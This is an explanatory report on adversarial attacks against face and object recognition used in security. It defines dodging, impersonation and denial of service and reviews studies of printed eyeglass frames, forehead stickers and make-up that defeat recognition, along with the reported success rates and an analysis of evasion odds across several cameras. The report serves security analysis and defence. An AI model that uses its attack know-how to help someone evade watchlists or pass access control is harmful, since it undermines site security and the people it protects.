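# Dodging, denial of service and impersonation as threats to face and object recognition in security

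## How face and object recognition systems reach a decision

Face recognition automatically compares facial images to establish whether they show the same person. Object recognition is the wider task of finding and classifying things in an image, such as people, cars, bags and weapons. Both rely on deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled images. Security systems routinely use them to unlock doors, check travellers against their passports and search crowds for faces on a list. An attacker may want to go unidentified (dodging), stop the system from producing usable answers (denial of service), or pass for someone it has on file (impersonation). The harm from each attack depends on how the system turns an image into a decision and on what follows from that decision.

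### From the camera to the door

When an employee walks up to an office door with a face recognition lock, for example, a camera beside the door captures a frame. A detector searches the frame for a face and returns a box around it. If it finds no face, the later stages cannot run. Software then crops the face and turns it upright, and a neural network converts the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train the network so that embeddings of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart. The system compares the new embedding with a stored one, which the same network produced from the employee's reference photo at enrolment, and calculates a similarity score. If the score is at or above a threshold, the system declares a match and the lock opens.

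Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition, adds two checks to this chain, one of which is quality control. Recognition works within a range of pose, lighting, blur and resolution that Grother calls a capture envelope; his example limits are 8 degrees of head roll and 5 degrees of turn or tilt. Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. In his slides, a face of only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high score against a different person, and both kinds of error increase as the head turns away from the camera. A system that rejects poor images and asks for another therefore helps avoid accepting strangers as well as inconveniencing its users.

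The other check, presentation attack detection (PAD), automatically tries to tell attacks from genuine presentations. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, cites the international standard, which defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device with the goal of interfering with the system's operation. People often call PAD liveness detection, but checking for life would not expose a living person wearing make-up to imitate someone else. Make-up alone is not proof of an attack either, since, as Busch points out, honest users wear it too.

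The system's owner chooses the threshold, which has no natural value because each developer scores on its own scale. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gives the pair a score of 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gives it 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, since fewer than 5 in 10 million pairs of strangers would score as high. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) states explicitly that a score is not the probability that two faces match.

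The response to a decision depends on the site. A door opens or stays shut, a border gate sends the traveller to an officer, and a surveillance camera raises an alert that may bring a guard. The owner also has to decide whether the system fails open and lets people pass, or fails closed and refuses them, when it has no answer because the camera has failed or the network is down. Some police searches use no threshold and return a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, whatever their scores, for a human reviewer to judge.

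Object recognition shares the first and last parts of this chain: capture, detection, threshold and action. A typical object detector locates and labels objects in one pass. For each candidate region, it outputs a box, a label and a confidence score. A clean-up step merges boxes that overlap on the same object, and the system ignores detections below a confidence threshold set by its owner. Object recognition usually lacks the middle part of the chain: enrolment, a gallery (the set of enrolled identities) and the comparison of embeddings. Its output is therefore a category, such as "person" or "suitcase", rather than an identity. Without enrolled identities, an attacker cannot impersonate anyone in the strict sense, but can still make the detector miss an object or mislabel it.

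### Verification, identification and classification

At a passport gate, the traveller claims an identity by handing over a document, and the system compares the live face with the photo in it. This is called verification, or 1:1 matching. In identification, or 1:N matching, the person claims no identity, and the system searches for the face in a gallery of N people. Security searches are nearly always open-set, meaning that the person may not be in the gallery and the system must be able to answer "no match". This is harder than verification because the algorithm must give a stranger's face a low score against all N people.

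Research on attacks often uses closed-set classification, in which the system picks the likeliest label from a fixed list. A classifier with labels for a thousand kinds of object will assign one of them even to a picture of something else, and a classifier whose labels are the names of ten colleagues will identify a stranger as one of the ten. A confidence threshold can add a "none of these" answer. This matters when reading experiments, because in a closed-set test without this option, an attack that makes the system mislabel a face always gives it someone else's label, whereas in an open-set search the same attack may produce no match.

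### Four error rates

Verification and identification can each produce false positives and false negatives, which gives four standard error rates. Each rate applies only at a stated threshold.

| Rate | Measured on | The error |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Single comparisons of two different people | The score reaches the threshold |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Single comparisons of two images of one person | The score falls below the threshold |
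| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people who are not in the gallery | At least one entry reaches the threshold |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for people who are in the gallery | The right entry does not come back at or above the threshold |

For a given algorithm, raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Owners usually pick a tolerable false positive rate and accept the resulting false negatives.

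Gallery size enters through the FPIR. Suppose that the FMR is 1 in 100,000 and that the gallery holds 1,000 people. A stranger steps up, and the system makes 1,000 comparisons. If these are independent, the chance that none of them goes wrong is (1 − 0.00001) to the power 1,000, or about 99%, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ 1%.

When the result is small, it is close to N × FMR. With 100,000 people in the gallery, the same algorithm at the same threshold would falsely match about 63% of strangers, and with 12 million, practically all of them. To bring false matches back to 1% of strangers at 12 million, the owner would need an FMR of roughly 1 in 1.2 billion. With a given algorithm, the owner would have to raise the threshold, and the system would then fail to recognise more of the people who are in the gallery.

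Real comparisons are not fully independent. All thousand use the same image of the same stranger, so anything unusual about that image affects every score. A blurred face may resemble many entries, and a stranger with an identical twin in the gallery will probably match however small the average FMR is. The FMR also varies between groups of people, and a low average can hide a high rate for some of them. For one algorithm at one fixed threshold, NIST found about 1 false match in 16,000 comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. By the formula above, a gallery of 100 such women would produce a false match in about three out of four searches for another woman from that group.

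The search software can also violate the assumption. The formula suits algorithms that carry out N separate comparisons and sort the results. NIST warns that it is wrong for algorithms that rescale each score based on the rest of the gallery, or that index the gallery so they can skip most comparisons. With some of these, the FPIR hardly grows with gallery size. I would therefore treat the 1% as a first estimate and rely on a trial with the actual gallery.

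### Access control and watchlists

An access control system grants something only after it finds a match. For example, it opens a door, lets a passenger through a gate or releases a drug from a pharmacy cabinet. A watchlist system withholds something or takes action against someone only after it finds a match, as when a stadium camera looks for banned supporters. The gallery it searches, called a watchlist, contains people whose presence should raise an alert.

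Access control systems can use identification (1:N search), as watchlist systems do, instead of verification. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), in its volume on airports, examines paperless boarding, where the system searches each face against a gallery of the travellers expected on the flight. The consequence of a match matters more than the type of search. NIST's 2025 slides mention casinos that look for high-spending guests. The camera and the search could be the same as those used to find banned gamblers, but a match may bring free hospitality.

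The security failure is a false match in access control and a missed match on a watchlist. At boarding, a false match may let a stowaway onto the plane, while a genuine passenger the system misses shows staff a paper boarding pass. If a watchlist camera misses a wanted person, that person walks by unnoticed, and if it falsely matches a bystander, the bystander faces a guard or the police. NIST describes boarding as hundreds of searches per flight, almost all for people who are in the gallery, and a watchlist as tens of thousands of searches a day, almost all for people who are not.

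At the aircraft, the 1% FPIR gives a stowaway a 1% chance of getting through by luck, and very few stowaways try. At a stadium with 20,000 visitors, the same rate produces about 200 false alerts in a day. If five listed people come and the camera catches all of them, only about 5 of the 205 alerts are correct. Guards would not tolerate this for long, so the owner raises the threshold, and some of the five then go undetected without trying to evade the system.

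### Adversarial examples

These rates do not account for anyone working against the system. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output, often through a change that a human viewer would miss or take for decoration. It works because the output depends on many pixels, so small changes that all push the score the same way can add up to a large one. In face recognition, the attacker tries either to lower the score against their own reference or to raise it against another person's. An attacker with white-box knowledge has the model's internals and can calculate which changes move the score most. A black-box attacker can at most observe outputs, and has to learn from repeated tries or develop the change on a substitute model in the hope that it carries over. The attacker's control over the change also depends on where it enters the system.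 In a presentation attack, the altered face or object is in front of the camera, and distance, light, angle and lens distort the change before it reaches the network. In an injection attack, a digital image or video enters behind the camera, and the attacker controls every pixel. Busch lists the capture device, the data channel and the store of references as the main points of attack. Many attacks at these points need no adversarial example, and a silicone mask or a replayed video may be enough.

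### Accuracy when nobody attacks

The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in most scenarios in the most recent results from NIST's one-to-many evaluation, including searches of police photographs against a gallery of 12 million identities. On the test that searches visa photos against border-crossing photos, it reported more than 40% fewer identification errors than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, so the earlier rate may already have been very low and the absolute improvement small.

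Grother said in June 2026 that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the photo there is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within the range the algorithm can handle. That range has become wide. He enrolled his own 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Photographs of him in shadow, with his head tilted 55 degrees, and in full profile all returned the right entry first, with a high score. A few searches failed or nearly failed, including one for which the right entry was not among the first 50 candidates. The demonstration used only one man's face, so it gives no error rate.

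His figures on ageing are more useful for estimating error rates. Searching a gallery of 1.6 million air travellers, a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled as young teenagers and came back ten years later. Recognition was best for people aged 30 to 60. Newer algorithms may well do better, but many installations run older ones, and two algorithms from 2014 failed on the Lennon photographs that the recent ones matched easily.

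These tests use stored photographs. The identification volume of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes the entrants as prototypes from developers' laboratories. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used a main dataset of 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photos of 12.3 million people. The people in such photos were not trying to fool the algorithm under test. NIST tests attack detection in a separate programme for image analysis, and Grother names attacks among the caveats to his 100% figure. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a first place at 12 million identities how often a mask, a printed pattern or an injected video would get through.

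## Dodging, denial of service and impersonation defined

NIST's accuracy tests measure unintended errors. Dodging and impersonation produce the same errors on purpose. A dodger needs a false negative, and an impersonator needs a false positive. In a denial of service, the system may return no answer at all. The detector's output, the similarity scores, the threshold and the gallery are enough to define dodging and impersonation exactly, but a definition of denial of service also needs a time limit.

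### Conditions on the output

Let x be the image of the attacker that reaches the system, G the gallery, t the threshold, and s(x, g) the similarity between x and a gallery entry g. Let a be the attacker's own entry, if the gallery has one, and b someone else's.

| Goal | Condition |
|---|---|
| Dodging, weaker condition | The detector finds no face, or s(x, a) < t |
| Dodging, stronger condition | The detector finds no face, or s(x, g) < t for every g in G |
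| Impersonation | The detector finds a face, and s(x, b) ≥ t for some b other than a |
| Denial of service | No usable answer arrives within the time in which it would matter |

The condition on a applies to every photograph of the attacker in the gallery. A person with no entry in the gallery has no correct match to avoid, so researchers have to enrol the attackers before testing dodging.

In verification, the system compares x only with the claimed identity, so b is fixed. In a search, b may be one chosen person or anyone in the gallery. At an office door that opens for all 300 employees, an intruder can pass as any of them. Some systems act only on the highest-scoring entry, and b must then outscore all the others, including a if the attacker has an entry.

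An impersonator also has more checks to pass. According to the testing part of the international standard on presentation attacks (ISO/IEC, 2024), an impersonator typically has to get past attack detection, the quality checks and the comparison, whereas someone concealing their identity does not need to match anything.

Denial of service leaves people without a usable answer and does not depend on any particular score. Those affected may be the attacker alone, one other person or everybody. Whether an answer is usable depends on who receives it. For example, alerts that arrive every ten seconds are not usable by two guards who cannot follow them all up.

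All of these conditions can also occur by accident. A man who has grown a beard may score below the threshold, a stranger may match by chance, and a camera may fail. The outcome is an attack only if someone intended it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the part of the standard that sets out its framework, notes that software cannot infer intent.

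Object detectors assign categories, where face recognition systems assign identities. A man who carries a rifle past a camera has dodged a weapon detector if no box labelled "weapon" reaches the confidence threshold at the rifle's position, whether the detector returns nothing there or a box labelled "umbrella".

### Why avoiding one's own entry may not be enough

The two conditions for dodging are the same when the system compares the attacker only with their own reference, but in a search one can be met without the other. Suppose a watchlist has a threshold of 0.60 and a listed man normally scores 0.82 against his own entry. He changes his appearance and the score falls to 0.41, but the same image scores 0.63 against another man on the list. The system has failed to recognise him but still raises an alert under the other man's name.

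ISO/IEC recognizes that a match to the wrong person can still expose an attacker. If any returned identity triggers an investigation that uncovers the attack, the system's designer would typically count the outcome as a success. But a guard who arrives with a photograph of the wrong person may simply see that it shows someone else and let the attacker go without investigating.

How often an altered face meets only the weaker condition, avoiding its own entry but matching another, depends on the gallery and the threshold. If the altered face behaves like a stranger's, the chance that it matches someone else on the list is about the FPIR. That was about 1% for 1,000 entries in the earlier example, so a man who avoids his own entry would nearly always avoid the rest too. With 100,000 entries, he would set off an alert 63% of the time. An adversarial pattern may match other entries more often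 than a stranger's face would, because lowering one score doesn't keep the others low, and the altered embedding may land near another entry.

Without a threshold, nobody can meet the stronger condition of matching no one. A police search that returns the eight most similar faces does so however weak the matches are, so a dodger aims for their own entry to rank ninth or lower. A closed-set classifier with no "none of these" answer must also assign every face to somebody. On a well-tuned watchlist, a dodger who avoids matching their own entry will usually match nobody, but in a closed-set classifier, the kind many experiments use, they will always be matched to someone else.

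*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes these goals using two sets of identities, one that the altered image should match and one that it should avoid. An attacker who only needs to avoid being matched to themselves puts their own identity in the set to avoid, and one who needs to avoid matching anyone in the gallery puts the entire gallery there. For impersonation, the set to match contains the target. The scheme also allows mixed goals, such as an image that people see as A and that the system matches to B but not to C. In small digital tests, the method made a picture of Albert Einstein match a randomly chosen person in ten out of ten trials, and made a randomly chosen face avoid its own identity in ten out of ten. Each trial had only one identity to match or avoid, so the tests did not cover avoiding an entire gallery.

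### The eyeglass experiments of 2016

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues named dodging and impersonation as two categories of attack on face recognition and tested both with patterned eyeglass frames. They wanted attacks that a person could carry out by changing only their appearance, without altering the digital image, and that bystanders would not notice, so that the wearer could plausibly blame a failure on chance.

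The networks they attacked were closed-set classifiers, which give a probability to each person they know. Such a network learns by reducing a loss, a number that is low when the right person gets a high probability. In simplified notation, the loss for person c is

L(x, c) = −log p(c | x).

At a probability of 0.85 the loss is about 0.16, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. An attacker adds a change r to the image and uses the same loss in one of two ways:

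- Dodging: choose r to make L(x + r, attacker) as large as possible.
- Impersonation: choose r to make L(x + r, target) as small as possible.

The attacker has white-box access and improves r in small steps. In dodging, the probability that the attacker loses can go to anyone else, but in impersonation it has to go to one particular person, which Sharif and colleagues expected to require larger changes to the face. For the physical trials, they looked for a single pattern that worked across many photographs of the wearer and that a printer and camera could reproduce.

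The researchers used three networks. The largest was an existing model that could recognize 2,622 celebrities and had reached 98.95% accuracy on a standard face-recognition test. They built the other two on top of it because the networks had to be able to recognize the people who wore the glasses. One could recognize ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities, and the other could recognize 143, including three of the researchers. On photographs reserved for testing, these two networks were 97.43% and 96.75% accurate, respectively.

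The first experiments were digital. When changes were allowed anywhere on the face, every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded against the largest network. When changes were confined to the frames, every attempt succeeded against all three networks, except for impersonation against the largest, which succeeded 91.67% of the time. The researchers guess that because this network knows so many people, other identities often lie between the attacker and the target. Digital success did not guarantee success in front of a camera, because the whole-face changes averaged 1.7 per pixel, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9.

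In the physical trials, three of the authors wore printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. Without the frames, the networks recognised all three people in every photograph, with a mean probability above 0.85.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
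|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97.22% | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | First author | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

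The first author reached the 80% figure only with larger frames, which covered 10% of the image instead of about 6%. With frames of the normal size, none of his photographs fooled the ten-person network. The authors suspect that the network had come to associate glasses with him, since he was the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photographs. He also needed the larger frames for his attempts to pass as Clive Owen.

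The success of impersonation depended heavily on the pair of attacker and target. The third author, a 41-year-old man, passed for Milla Jovovich in most photographs, but for two other pairs, impersonation worked in only about one photograph in six. Sharif and colleagues point out that this rate may be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts.

The threshold changes that assessment. For the ten-person network, the chosen threshold was a probability of 0.85, which accepted 92.31% of correct identifications and no false ones in the test data. For the larger network it was 0.90, which accepted 92.01% of correct identifications and 0.4% of false ones. At these settings, both of the weak pairs fell to 0%. With so few photographs, the true rate could still be several per cent, but unlimited attempts would no longer be an obvious way to gain access.

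A threshold has the opposite effect on dodging, because letting the classifier answer "nobody" can only reduce how often it names the wearer. The study gives no dodging rates with a threshold. It reports the mean probability that remained for the wearer, which was 0.35 in the hardest case and 0.03 or less in the others, but not the probability of the top-ranked name. The results therefore establish the weaker condition, that the network fails to name the wearer, but not how often it would have matched a dodger to another person it was trained to recognize, with enough confidence to trigger an alert.

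In a smaller experiment, the researchers attacked Face++, a commercial cloud service, using only digital images and without knowing its internals. They trained it on the same ten people, and it returned the three most likely names with scores. Impersonation succeeded for all four pairs of attacker and target in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. The researchers concentrated on impersonation because randomly coloured glasses immediately worked for dodging on several images.

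They also tried to keep the detector from finding a face at all, which they called an invisibility attack and treated separately from dodging. They did so partly because a detector depends less than a recogniser on the particular people in its training data, so one method might work against many systems. A person who wants privacy may also prefer to go undetected, because being misidentified could throw suspicion on someone else. They avoided the Viola-Jones detector, then the most popular one, in 19 of 20 photographs. When they added accessories to the images first, they avoided it in all 20, and the average change per pixel fell from 16.06 to 3.01. They left physical tests of this attack to future work.

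The physical results come from white-box attacks on networks trained to recognize 10 or 143 people. The tests took place indoors in controlled light, and the three wearers were also authors. The researchers did not ask bystanders whether they noticed anything odd. The study shows that dodging and impersonation were both achievable against good networks of that period, but its percentages do not apply to a watchlist search or to a gate with attack detection.

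Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, later tested both goals on five face recognition systems and found the open-set ones more vulnerable than the closed-set ones. They use "open-set" in a different sense, to mean that the people tested were not in the network's training data. They tested these systems on verification, and their accessories were digital renderings. The finding suggests that closed-set experiments may understate the danger at a 1:1 gate, but it does not show how well dodging works in a gallery search.

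### Other names for the same goals

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model outputs, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. In a closed-set face classifier, untargeted attacks are dodging and targeted attacks are impersonation. This correspondence fails in a system with a gallery and a threshold, because an intruder willing to enter as any of 300 employees has no particular target but still needs a match. ISO/IEC counts such a person as an impostor, and mentions the term "wolf artefact" for an object meant to match arbitrary enrolled people.

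The taxonomy groups attackers' objectives by the property they violate: integrity, availability or privacy. An integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that suit the attacker. The main integrity violation against a system already in use is evasion, which covers altered inputs that change the output and so includes both dodging and impersonation. The taxonomy includes a real case from ID.me, a US identity-checking service that found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. Someone who presents another person's picture to such a check generally wants a match, although "evasion" in ordinary language suggests avoiding one.

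In the same taxonomy, an availability breakdown disrupts the ability of "other users or processes" to get timely and reliable access to the system. This is close to denial of service but narrower. A woman whose face goes undetected has not kept anyone else from using the system, so by this definition her case would be an integrity breakdown.

Another NIST group uses "evasion" more narrowly. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, Ngan, Grother and Hom tested 82 attack detection algorithms from 45 developers in two scenarios. NIST describes these as impersonation, in which someone imitates a specific other person, and evasion, in which someone tries not to look like themselves. A man who wears a mask of someone else's face to get through a gate is therefore an evader under the taxonomy but an impersonator in the test.

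The ISO/IEC standard has terms for the types of attacker rather than the types of attack. An impostor wants the system to recognise them as someone else, and a concealer wants to avoid recognition. ISO/IEC documents contain both conditions for dodging. The framework part of the standard uses the stronger one, defining a concealer as someone who intends to evade recognition as any individual known to the system. ISO/IEC's general vocabulary of biometrics, which Busch quotes, uses the weaker one, in which an identity concealer tries to avoid a match with their own reference. The standard has no third role for a person who wants to stop the system from working, although its definition of a presentation attack is wide enough to cover that aim.

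Research on object detectors often names attacks by their effect on the bounding boxes. Vanishing removes the box around a real object, fabrication adds a box where there is no object, and mislabelling keeps the box but changes the category. Vanishing and mislabelling are both ways to dodge when the correct label would have raised an alarm. Fabrication can amount to denial of service if it adds enough false boxes to make the output useless.

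| Vocabulary | Dodging | Impersonation | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | Dodging; invisibility if no face is found | Impersonation | No term |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Evasion, usually untargeted | Evasion, usually targeted | Availability breakdown |
| ISO/IEC | Concealer | Impostor | No term |
| Ngan and colleagues | Evasion | Impersonation | No term |
| Object detection | Vanishing or mislabelling | None in the strict sense | Vanishing or fabrication on a large scale |

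### Undetected faces and the meaning of denial of service

Authors disagree on whether an undetected face counts as dodging. *Invisible Mask* (2018) reports a successful dodging attack in a test where a volunteer wearing an infrared device turned his head in front of a camera for five seconds and the software found no face in any frame. Sharif and colleagues treat such cases separately from dodging. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, defines dodging as having one's face mistaken for any other arbitrary face, which is nearly the wording of the 2016 study. Taken literally, this definition excludes both an undetected face and a "no match" result, though a wanted person would prefer either to being identified as someone else.

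Vassilev and colleagues add to the confusion by loosely describing the eyeglass frames as a way to "evade detection". The physical trials tested recognition, and the separate attempts to avoid detection used only digital images.

Sources also disagree about whether the attacker wants to go undetected. Busch lists evading face detection among the things a concealer may do. ISO/IEC, in its part on testing, treats a failure to capture usable features as undesirable for the attacker, because it may lead to another attempt or a special procedure. Both can be right, depending on the site. At a border gate, the traveller stands in front of the camera, and an officer will want to know why there is no picture. In a crowd, nobody may notice that the software has missed one face among hundreds.

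"Denial of service" comes from network security, where it means keeping legitimate users from a service. Applied to cameras, it may mean that the system fails to detect people or objects, responds too late, or rejects people it should accept. Vassilev and colleagues list both energy-latency attacks and poisoning. Energy-latency attacks aim to make a model use more computing time or power, and they require only the ability to submit inputs. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data or the model so that the model later works poorly for its users.

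Below, denial of service covers missing detections, late answers and refusals of legitimate users, provided that somebody causes them deliberately. It also covers floods of false detections that make the output unusable. Dodging covers every case in which the system fails to identify a person or object that it should identify, at whatever stage the failure occurs. Some events therefore belong to both categories:

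- A listed person whose face goes undetected has dodged, and has also caused a denial of service for one subject.
- A listed person whom the system detects, compares and fails to match has only dodged.
- An unlisted passer-by who avoids detection for the sake of privacy has caused a denial of service for one subject, but has dodged nothing, because the system had no identity to find.

On a watchlist, dodging fully succeeds only when it meets the stronger condition. Impersonation is separate from dodging, because an image that matches someone else may still match the attacker. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that most successful impersonations failed to dodge in black-box tests.

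### Attacks that the three goals leave out

Only some deliberate false alarms fit these three categories. If an accomplice makes a watchlist camera report a wanted man who is somewhere else, this meets the definition of impersonation, although the purpose is to mislead the police. Sharif and colleagues mention a similar plan, in which surveillance systems in distant places "detect" the same person. False alarms so frequent that guards stop responding are a denial of service. A single false detection of an object, such as a nonexistent weapon, that draws guards away from an entrance fits none of the three, because nobody has gone unidentified or passed for an enrolled person and the system is still working. This case needs its own category, and the object detection term "fabrication" will serve.

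Tampering at enrolment describes when and where an attack happens, and its goal is usually dodging, denial of service or impersonation. ISO/IEC notes that a person may enrol someone else's features, synthetic features that belong to nobody, "universal" features common to many people, or features that they can later alter consistently. Another method is morphing, in which an applicant submits a photograph manipulated to match two or more people. If the photograph goes into a passport, both the holder and an accomplice can use the passport at a gate. ISO/IEC leaves morphing out of its series on presentation attacks because morphing concerns the submitted image, not what happens in front of the sensor.

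The accomplice at the gate is an impersonator because the passport carries another person's name. The similarity score is still accurate in a sense, since the stored picture does resemble the accomplice. In the definition, b must therefore mean the entry under another person's name, whatever image it contains. Enrolment fraud then counts as impersonation, and no fourth goal is needed. A security review still needs to consider it separately, because the thresholds and attack detection at the gate may not catch it.

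Theft of face data needs its own category. Vassilev and colleagues place it under privacy compromise, which includes reconstructing training data and finding out whether a given person's data were in the training set. Sharif and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed images of enrolled people from a face recognition network. Stolen images can help with a later impersonation, but the system can keep giving correct answers during the theft, so no test of its output will reveal the theft. Enrolled people also lose privacy even if nobody ever uses the images at a door, and they cannot replace their faces as they would a password.

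These definitions also omit coercion, in which someone forces an employee to look into the camera or holds a phone up to its unconscious owner. This is not impersonation as defined here, because the system correctly matches the enrolled person's face, but the attacker still gets in. ISO/IEC classes the coerced use of a real biometric characteristic as a presentation attack and calls it the most difficult type to detect automatically. A better matching algorithm would not prevent it, so anyone worried about it has to rely on something outside face recognition, such as a guard or a duress code.

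## Dodging: passing a watchlist without being identified

To pass a watchlist camera unnoticed, a listed person has to keep their match score below the threshold against every entry, in every frame in which the detector finds their face. A camera that records ten frames a second captures about forty frames of a man who is in view for four seconds. In the simplest design, a single frame at or above the threshold raises the alert, so the outcome depends on his highest score rather than his average.

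### Moving away from one face or towards another

Many face recognition systems compare embeddings by the angle between them. The score, cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Embeddings of two photographs of the same person usually form a small angle, and those of two strangers usually form close to a right angle. An embedding typically contains several hundred numbers, so it can move in hundreds of independent directions. Nearly any large movement takes it away from the person's own reference, but only movement in a particular direction brings it close to a chosen stranger. This is why dodging usually needs a smaller change to the face than impersonation.

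Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested dodging and impersonation with printed stickers. Their method, PadvFace, calculates a pattern for a rectangular forehead sticker and allows for printing errors, bending of the sticker, head pose, light and expression. Ten people wore the stickers in front of a camera that moved a few degrees in each direction on a rail. The tests covered three light levels and four expressions and produced 5,880 images. The researchers had full knowledge of the network they attacked, a version of ArcFace, which many studies use as a target.

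Dodging stickers lowered the average similarity between ten subjects and their own reference photos from 0.92 to 0.31. One subject's score fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the most resistant subject still scored 0.51. When the same people wore stickers meant to make them resemble another participant, their average similarity to that participant rose only from 0.09 to 0.30. In angular terms, the dodging stickers moved the embedding about 49 degrees further from its reference, while the impersonation stickers moved it about 12 degrees closer to the target.

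Zheng and colleagues reported similarities rather than success rates because a success rate would depend on the threshold. By their figures for each subject, at a threshold of 0.30, five of the ten would have dodged on average and five would have passed for their target. At 0.40, nine would have dodged and two would have passed. *Phantom* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used thresholds between 0.17 and 0.41 on four other models, at a false match rate of 1%. A watchlist of 1,000 people needs a far lower false match rate, and so a higher threshold, which makes dodging easier and impersonation harder.

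The sticker study is now five years old. Some of its conditions made dodging harder than it would be against a real watchlist, and others made it easier. The reference photos came from the same test programme, so the subjects started with a higher match score than someone whose police photograph is ten years old. But the attackers knew the model, and they tested other models only for impersonation. The sticker was also conspicuous. Zheng and colleagues left that problem to future work because they considered attack performance far from satisfactory even without trying to make the sticker inconspicuous.

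*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that compared dodging with impersonation on systems the attacker did not know. The organisers altered digital photographs using one face recognition model and tested them on models that other teams had built to withstand attack. Against the winning entry, the two methods used for both goals prevented a match 41% and 14% of the time, and achieved impersonation 20% and 6% of the time. The organisers conclude that disrupting a match is generally easier than impersonating a specific person. Impersonation succeeded slightly more often than dodging against the weakest of the four entries, but that entry's equal error rate on unaltered photographs was 39%, not far from guessing.

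The same asymmetry applies to objects. Someone carrying a prohibited item needs the system only to give it a harmless label, no matter which one, and it is generally easier to move an object out of one category than into a particular other one.

### Five cameras instead of one

Suppose a woman on a watchlist passes five cameras in a station, and each one identifies her 90% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that all five miss her is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. An attack that cuts the identification rate to 20% raises that chance to 0.8^5, or about 33%, so she would still trigger an alert on about two visits out of three. To give her a 95% chance of passing all five unidentified, the attack would have to cut each camera's rate to about 1%.

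In practice, the results from the five cameras are correlated. A listed person brings the same face and disguise to each camera, and the system compares her with the same reference photo, usually with the same algorithm. If that photo is fifteen years old, she may be harder to identify at all five. An average identification rate of 90% may therefore combine very different rates for different people. For example, nine out of ten listed people might have good photos and be identified by each camera 99% of the time, while the tenth has a poor photo and is identified only 9% of the time. The average is still 90%, but about 6% of listed people would pass all five cameras unidentified, compared with 1 in 100,000 if the results were independent.

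The same happens under attack. Suppose each camera identifies four out of five wearers of a disguise 5% of the time and the fifth 80% of the time. The average is 20%, as before, but the chance that none of the five cameras flags the wearer is about 62% instead of 33%. Shared causes like this always raise that chance for a given average. In the extreme case, where the five cameras always agree, four of them add nothing, and the chance is 10% without the attack and 80% with it.

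Consecutive frames from one camera are even more alike, since the light and the angle of the head change little in a tenth of a second. Forty frames may therefore give only a few independent chances to identify someone. With cameras on opposite sides of a corridor, a person who turns away from one turns towards the other. A miss at the first then makes a hit at the second more likely, and the chance of passing both can be lower than if the two results were independent. An owner can therefore get more from five cameras by varying their height, angle and lighting.

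More cameras also produce more false alerts. If 1% of bystanders falsely match at each camera, about 5% will match at least once in five independent passes. At a stadium with 20,000 visitors, that is nearly 1,000 people. The owner may have to raise the threshold, which undoes part of the benefit of the extra cameras.

Some systems link the frames of one person into a track and combine the evidence before they decide. A single frame that happens to help the system or the person evading it then matters less. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) credits Wiyatno and Xu with showing in 2019 that an attack on a tracker has a different objective from an attack on a detector in one frame, because the effect has to last.

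### Make-up and face paint

In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) tested dodging on something close to a real watchlist. They put 20 volunteers on the list and filmed them in a corridor with two cameras at different angles and in different light. Software identified where make-up would most disrupt one known model, and a make-up artist then applied it, using only everyday styles and colours. The system in the corridor ran a different model that the attackers could not access.

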